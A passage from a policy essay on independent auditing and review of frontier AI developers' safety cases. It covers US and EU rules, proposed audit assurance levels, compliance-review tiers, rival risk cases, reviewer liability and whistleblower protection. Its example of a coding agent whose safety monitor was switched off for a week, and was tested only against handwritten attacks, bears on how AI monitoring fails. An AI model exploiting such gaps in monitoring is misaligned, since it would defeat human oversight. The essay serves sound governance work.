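| EU code, for developers that sign | Yes, with two exceptions | Test the model | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nothing specified | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Nothing specified | The developer |
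| Illinois's act, from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Check compliance | The developer |

None of these rules requires an outsider to judge whether the safety argument is sound. They also all let the developer choose the outsider, whereas Norway's finance ministry doesn't let the country's road agency choose its own outside reviewers.

California has since enacted two laws on the supply of reviewers, both in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe duties for the agency and these organisations, but none for developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Developers may therefore be able to find a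 state-approved reviewer in California by the time Illinois requires them to have an auditor.

Elsewhere the idea is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft that would require such organisations to obtain a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) order a study of whether a framework for them is feasible. A Minnesota licensing bill went to a House committee in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026).

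### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more demanding review. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. This comes close to reviewing a safety case's argument, though the aim is to verify the argument rather than to break it.

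The proposal grades audits by how much a reader can conclude from them, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a clean report would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline | A particular system looks sound, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The finding covers more of the company and relies less on its statements |
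| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditors took still less on trust |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything important |

Trust in the company can make a large difference. In the earlier example, three safety cases in ten have a serious fault, and a clean report from a reviewer who exposes 72% of faults lowers the chance of one to about 11%. Suppose that in a fifth of the faulty cases the developer has hidden the evidence, and that a reviewer who relies on the developer's information never finds those faults. The share of faults exposed falls to

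*0.8 × 0.72 ≈ 0.58*

and a clean report leaves a 15% chance of a serious fault.

This proposal requires an audit to include access to nonpublic information, so the review of DeepMind's published paper would not count as one. METR's spring reviews of Anthropic probably belong at AAL-1. The employee-like access that METR received in October may be closer to AAL-2, at least for the subjects it covered.

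Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An audit of the coding agent might lapse when the developer updates the agent or changes the monitor.

The proposal aims to protect auditors' independence through standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as the pooled fees tried in Gujarat. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest that such a body would need protection from politicians and from the firms it inspects. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand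 for these audits.

### Three tiers of compliance review

Homewood and colleagues have a narrower subject, whether a company follows its own framework, but they set out the practical choices in more detail.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
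| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also technical systems and evidence of how procedures work in practice |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a light set of specific checks | Turn it into a comprehensive set of checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
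| If the company is not complying | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until the key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A reviewer at the minimalist tier is unlikely to find a fault that the company has not already made public. In a comprehensive review, the reviewer could examine the monitoring system itself, and so might discover that the coding agent's monitor had been off for a week. That finding might delay some planned releases, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault quickly.

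Even the comprehensive tier does not include an adequacy review of the framework itself, though readers could easily assume from the tier's name that it does.

### A rival risk case for the regulator

Under another proposal, a regulator would receive both the developer's safety case and a "risk case" before a release. In the risk case, a separate team argues that the release is too dangerous. (Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was only a new name for the safety case itself.) For the coding agent, the separate team might argue that the monitor has been tested only against handwritten attacks, that customers can switch it off, and that a single missed change in a payment system could cost more than the agent earns.

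In the experiments, the buyers' and sellers' agents whose biases cancelled out had all read the same file. The people writing the risk case would therefore need the developer's test results and logs as well as its finished document. Somebody other than the developer should pay them.

A determined critic can write a risk case against almost anything, as the DeepMind reviewers' broadest objections showed. A regulator could require reviewers to rank their doubts and state what evidence would settle each one. The developer could then answer the most serious doubts before release, and the regulator could see which ones remained.

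The AI Office would be a natural recipient of an independent review because it already gets the developer's justification. But the office will gain little from a second long document if its staff barely have time to read the first. When the European Commission published the code, the code's lead drafters supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and said it urgently needed to recruit world-leading technical staff.

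### Letting reviewers in without letting secrets out

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving reviewers access, since a leak could help criminals get around a safeguard or a competitor copy a training method. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure presumably includes suppliers and contractors, so it is weak evidence about reviewers in particular. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, dividing sensitive work among them, and keeping some documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security.

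Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. An AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive even for that. This would bring back some of the need for trust that deep access is supposed to remove, especially if the developer supplied the AI system. METR faced the same difficulty when it relied on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The reviewer could at least test the system first by planting known problems in a sample and counting how many it reports.

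Giving a reviewer secure access leaves open how much everyone else gets to see. In November, METR saw evidence inside Anthropic that the public could not see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public receives a redacted version. This works best if at least one reader of the full version can delay a release and has no stake in it.

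### Can people harmed by a model sue its reviewer?

None of these rules gives individuals a clear way to hold reviewers liable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose penalties on developers, not on reviewers. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act creates no right for individuals to sue. Only the attorney general enforces the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The European code's commitments apply to the developers that sign it.

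SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other law in place, so an injured person could still try an ordinary negligence claim against a reviewer. They would have to persuade a court that the reviewer owed them a duty of care, although the reviewer had probably never dealt with them. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster. A developer could blame the reviewer, who might then be drawn into a lawsuit even though the act sets no standard for the reviewer's work.

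A contract could create a duty, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers grant access. The terms published by METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly concern access, confidentiality and redactions. A reviewer who reveals a secret may therefore be breaking a contract with a very rich company, while a reviewer who overlooks a danger has probably broken no duty to the people it harms. Under DeAngelo's condition, this makes reporting a problem riskier for the reviewer than staying silent.

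An early version of California's SB 813, summarised by CalMatters, dealt with lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by AI. If an approved body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have made a lenient certificate valuable to the developer, and the victim would have had no obvious claim against the body that issued it. The digest of the final law contains no such presumption.

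If reviewers were liable to the public for faults they missed or did not report, they would have a financial reason to spend longer on the logs and to resist a developer who wanted a milder report. Victims would also have another source of compensation if the developer went bankrupt.

But the possible losses are far larger than the fees. Suppose a reviewer charges $1 million, and one review in 200 ends in a claim for $1 billion, the level of property damage at which SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic. The expected cost per review is

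*$1 billion ÷ 200 = $5 million*

or five times the fee. A cap of $20 million would reduce it to $100,000. METR takes no fee for its assessments, so it would have no income from them to set against even the smaller sum. After the Clem7 settlements, AECOM reportedly gave up forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia, and AI has far fewer reviewers to lose.

Reviewers who stayed might protect themselves with hedged opinions. A statement such as "We found no evidence of unacceptable risk in the material supplied" is hard to sue over but would not help a decision-maker much. The lack of an agreed standard adds to the problem. The judge in Ridge's case could compare its work with professional guidance and surveyors' usual methods, but a judge in an AI case might have to decide what a competent reviewer would have done when the profession does not agree.

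Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed so that they don't leave a gap in liability. One way to do this would be to hold reviewers liable for false statements about their work, such as claiming to have read logs they never opened, but not for honest judgements about hard questions. Under such a rule, QinetiQ would have faced a serious risk of liability for signing off the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports, while the DeepMind reviewers would have faced little, even if they had misjudged the strength of a test. A court could check what reviewers did without deciding how dangerous the model was, and an insurer would find the risk much easier to price.

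### Protection for reviewers and whistleblowers

The European code has the strongest protection for reviewers. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and must not retaliate against them for testing it or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat, among other rules. The developer can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days. OpenAI's power to redact evidence and Anthropic's former veto over METR's reviews had no comparable limit.

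SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law does not mention outside reviewers, so one who discovers a danger after signing a confidentiality agreement cannot be confident that the law protects them.

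The law also limits protection to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside assessors, so an OpenAI employee who told Apollo Research about a hidden fault would have less protection than one who told the state. Adding accredited reviewers to the list would be a small change that could help them find more faults.

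New York removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois does protect employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Cost, delay and the shortage of reviewers

Reviews cost money and take up the time of engineers, managers and lawyers. Homewood and colleagues note that some of these burdens are the same however small the review is, so they are hardest on small companies. This is a weak objection to rules that apply only to large companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer under SB 53. That sum matters more to a reviewer without its own funding, who may have to ask the company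 under review for the resources to investigate it.

Delay is a more serious problem for a company racing competitors. A yearly compliance audit need not delay any release, but a developer could launch several models between audits. The 20 business days in the European code are about four weeks, whereas METR needed 52 days in the spring just to produce the versions it sent to Anthropic for checking. A reviewer could start much of the work while the model was still in training, as Apollo Research's embedded assessors plan to do. The reviewer would then only have to check the final test results and anything that had changed.

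The shortage of qualified reviewers is the best argument for introducing mandatory reviews slowly. If every developer needed a review next month, the existing organisations could not do them all well, and new firms might sell quick approvals. But few people will train as reviewers or start a firm until developers have to hire them. interface argues that a default duty gives new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and requiring audits, a much shorter wait than under the California draft that would have delayed them until 2030.

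The EU exempts developers that search for a reviewer and fail to find one, which allows the duty to begin before there are enough reviewers. However, the exemption also gives a developer that doesn't want a review a reason not to search very hard. The code requires the developer to justify the failed search in its model report. The AI Office could check that justification by asking the evaluators who answered the public call why they were not chosen.
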